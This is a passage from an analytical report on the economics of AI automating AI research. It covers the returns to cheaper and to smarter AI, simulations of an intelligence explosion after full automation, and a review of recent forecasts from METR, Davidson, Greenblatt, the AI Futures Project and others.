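Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the same halving raises the ceiling about sixfold. Cheaper AI brings output closer to the ceiling without raising it.

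Each kind of progress has its own return, r, and both must exceed 1. For cheaper AI, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. The cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, not counting cheaper hardware. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of training efficiency, which range from 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold a year, and settles on 2.5-fold a year for overall efficiency. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

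To estimate the return to smarter AI, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together with the effect on the ceiling, this gives a return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input.

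| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Smarter AI | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from noisy data about the past. The more robust finding is that making AI more efficient to run had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to be the obstacle. Progress never sustained its own acceleration in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing how quickly AI is becoming more efficient to run would therefore settle more of the question than knowing all the other inputs.

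The estimate is so close to 1 that small choices of method can move it to the other side. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. If research input tripled every year, as they assume, the return for cheaper AI would fall from 1.07 to 0.84.

The estimate for smarter AI may be too high, because it assumes that AI masters research tasks from shortest to longest. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment, including some short ones. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If all the other work still needed people, the share that needed them fell by about a quarter in five months. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of about two-thirds. Using Anthropic's slower rate instead lowers the return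 for smarter AI to just under 1. That figure is probably too low, since AI also did some of the remaining work under closer supervision.

The model leaves out experiment compute, and the need for it could make the true threshold much harder to reach. The model also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any person as only a more efficient way to do the same task, so it will underestimate the acceleration if superhuman research judgment turns out to be very valuable.

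### Simulating the year after full automation

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how far an acceleration would go. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
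| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| q, the effect of more parallel labour on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, q, is λ multiplied by labour's weight in research. The room for improvement is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first such AI would take 100 to a million times as much compute as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning. They guess that the best possible software could be at least 10,000 times as efficient as the brain, partly because people spend little of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research.

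In each step, software doubles and the simulation works out how long the next doubling will take:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,q(1/r-1)}$$

It then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when there is no room left for improvement.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software's usefulness for research had been doubling every three months. With the median inputs, an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. Because r is 1.2, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. There is room for 44 doublings, so each one lowers r by about 0.027, and r drops below 1 after eight of them. The doubling time falls to just under ten days, then rises to about a month by the 26th doubling.

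Those 26 doublings take almost exactly a year and equal six and a half years of software progress at the earlier pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had produced half of all AI progress, so the doublings count as a little over three years of overall progress.

In the median case, most of that result comes from the sudden arrival of full automation, and little comes from self-sustaining acceleration. If the doubling time had stayed at 11 days, the company would still have fitted 32 doublings into the year, equivalent to four years of overall progress. A much larger acceleration needs an r well above 1 and a distant ceiling.

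Across all of their simulations, Davidson and Houlden found the following probabilities.

| Amount of overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises against trusting more than one significant figure. The results barely changed when the model included the time needed to train new AI systems. The main conclusion also held when AI took over research gradually. Growth in compute would increase the totals.

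Chan and colleagues get a larger speedup by assuming that r does not fall. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about 18 months. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the pace starts at 8 times the old one and peaks at about 9 times. How quickly good ideas run out therefore matters as much as whether r starts above 1.

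### What METR's findings changed

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave Davidson a reason to revisit the loop in November 2026. Davidson saw strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because it was already speeding up research more than he had realised and was itself improving faster. He found only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which depends on what happens after full automation. He went through the loop one link at a time:

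- **From higher ECI scores to more research labour.** This link looked much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, and he would have expected that to produce far less extra labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** This looked slightly stronger. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
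- **From more research effort to higher ECI scores.** This looked a bit stronger, because some of the recent speed-up seemed to come from progress getting easier.

On Davidson's view, the speed-up points to a stronger loop even if AI didn't cause it, because if progress became faster without much extra labour, each unit of research effort must be producing more. Davidson allows an exception if growth in hiring or experiment compute sped up. Tadepalli has argued that growth in research compute did speed up, so the exception may well apply.

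In the first version, on November 12, Davidson wrote that the doubled pace ruled out strong views about compute bottlenecks that some economists hold. In the November 18 version, Davidson wrote only that the doubled pace counts against the most extreme of those views. I think the later wording is right, because METR's evidence was about training compute and did not show how much compute Anthropic was using for experiments.

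Davidson's overall verdict was that the question "could still go either way".

### Forecasts that events have begun to test

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 is the easiest to check, because the year is nearly over. He first expected AI progress to be a bit slower than in 2025, as measured by effective compute or something like the ECI. In the spring, he changed this to "a decent amount faster" in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. AI agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, with little help from him.

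The revised forecast looks right so far. Based on the trend fitted up to June, the best ECI score should have been about 156 at the start of the year. By November it was 174, a pace of about 21 points a year, compared with about 15 in 2025. Some of that gain may come from changes to the index, and the latest score is a single result. Greenblatt revised his forecast partly because he expected companies to greatly increase training compute, but METR found no such acceleration at Anthropic.

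Within weeks, Cotra's January guess that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 also looked much too low. Both she and Greenblatt had underestimated AI's ability at programming, the part of AI research where it was already strongest.

In a pilot study from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups directly about acceleration: eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records on other subjects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that the experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

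Nobody can score this forecast yet, but the target is closer than it sounds because progress in the baseline period was relatively slow. The best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year between late 2021 and April 2024. If that was typical of the whole baseline period, and effective compute keeps its usual relationship with the ECI, a threefold acceleration means a rise of about 50 points in two years. The best score rose by about 34 points in the two years to November 2026. Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year would reach the target if it lasted two years. The median forecasts now look too low to me, although part of the acceleration since 2024 came from reasoning models rather than from AI doing AI research.

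The two groups gave closer forecasts when they imagined AI that was better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. They still disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

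In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. AI's results in mathematics support this forecast, but AI's weak research judgment counts against it. The forecast is about ability, so it could come true without any self-sustaining acceleration.

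### Forecasts that measure different things

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, includes some of the best-known projections of how much AI will speed up research. According to Forethought, it forecasts that software progress will be 5 times as fast once AI is better than people at coding, and 417 times as fast once AI is better than the best human researchers. Davidson and Houlden calculate that these forecasts amount to about six years of progress in eight months. Their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

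METR's doubling is not directly comparable to the scenario's fivefold figure, because METR estimated the overall pace, which includes the effect of growing compute, while the scenario's figure covers software alone. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That is a substantial part of the way to fivefold, but the scenario's figure applies to AI that has fully taken over coding, and Anthropic still employs people to do some of it.

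The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts several times since. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the group published *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Because these forecasts have moved by years within a few months, they are a poor basis for planning around a particular date.

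Other forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all of the research, not how fast progress will be. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, did not expect this in 2026. He thought it would probably be harder for leading models than for small ones, because leading models are expensive and depend on the work of many people. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the same date at a bit below 30%, about double his earlier figure. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he roughly expected it in 2030 or 2031. Part of the difference between his forecast and Clark's may come from their definitions, since an AI could build a successor without doing everything a leading company's researchers do.

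The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is good evidence against assuming that AI will stall just below the best people in a field. But research on AI may not follow the same path, because a computer can check a proof, while checking an idea about AI may take a large training run.

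Ege Erdil, an AI researcher and co-author of the estimates of r for software, expects a longer wait. In a debate on November 27, 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed more horsepower but also new kinds of farming, transport, law and finance, and people moving to cities. On this view, very capable AI can't transform the economy until many other things change too.

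That argument is stronger for the whole economy than for AI research, which happens in a few companies that can reorganise quickly. Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a more direct objection in an essay. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. No company has held its compute fixed long enough to test this. In the November debate, Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
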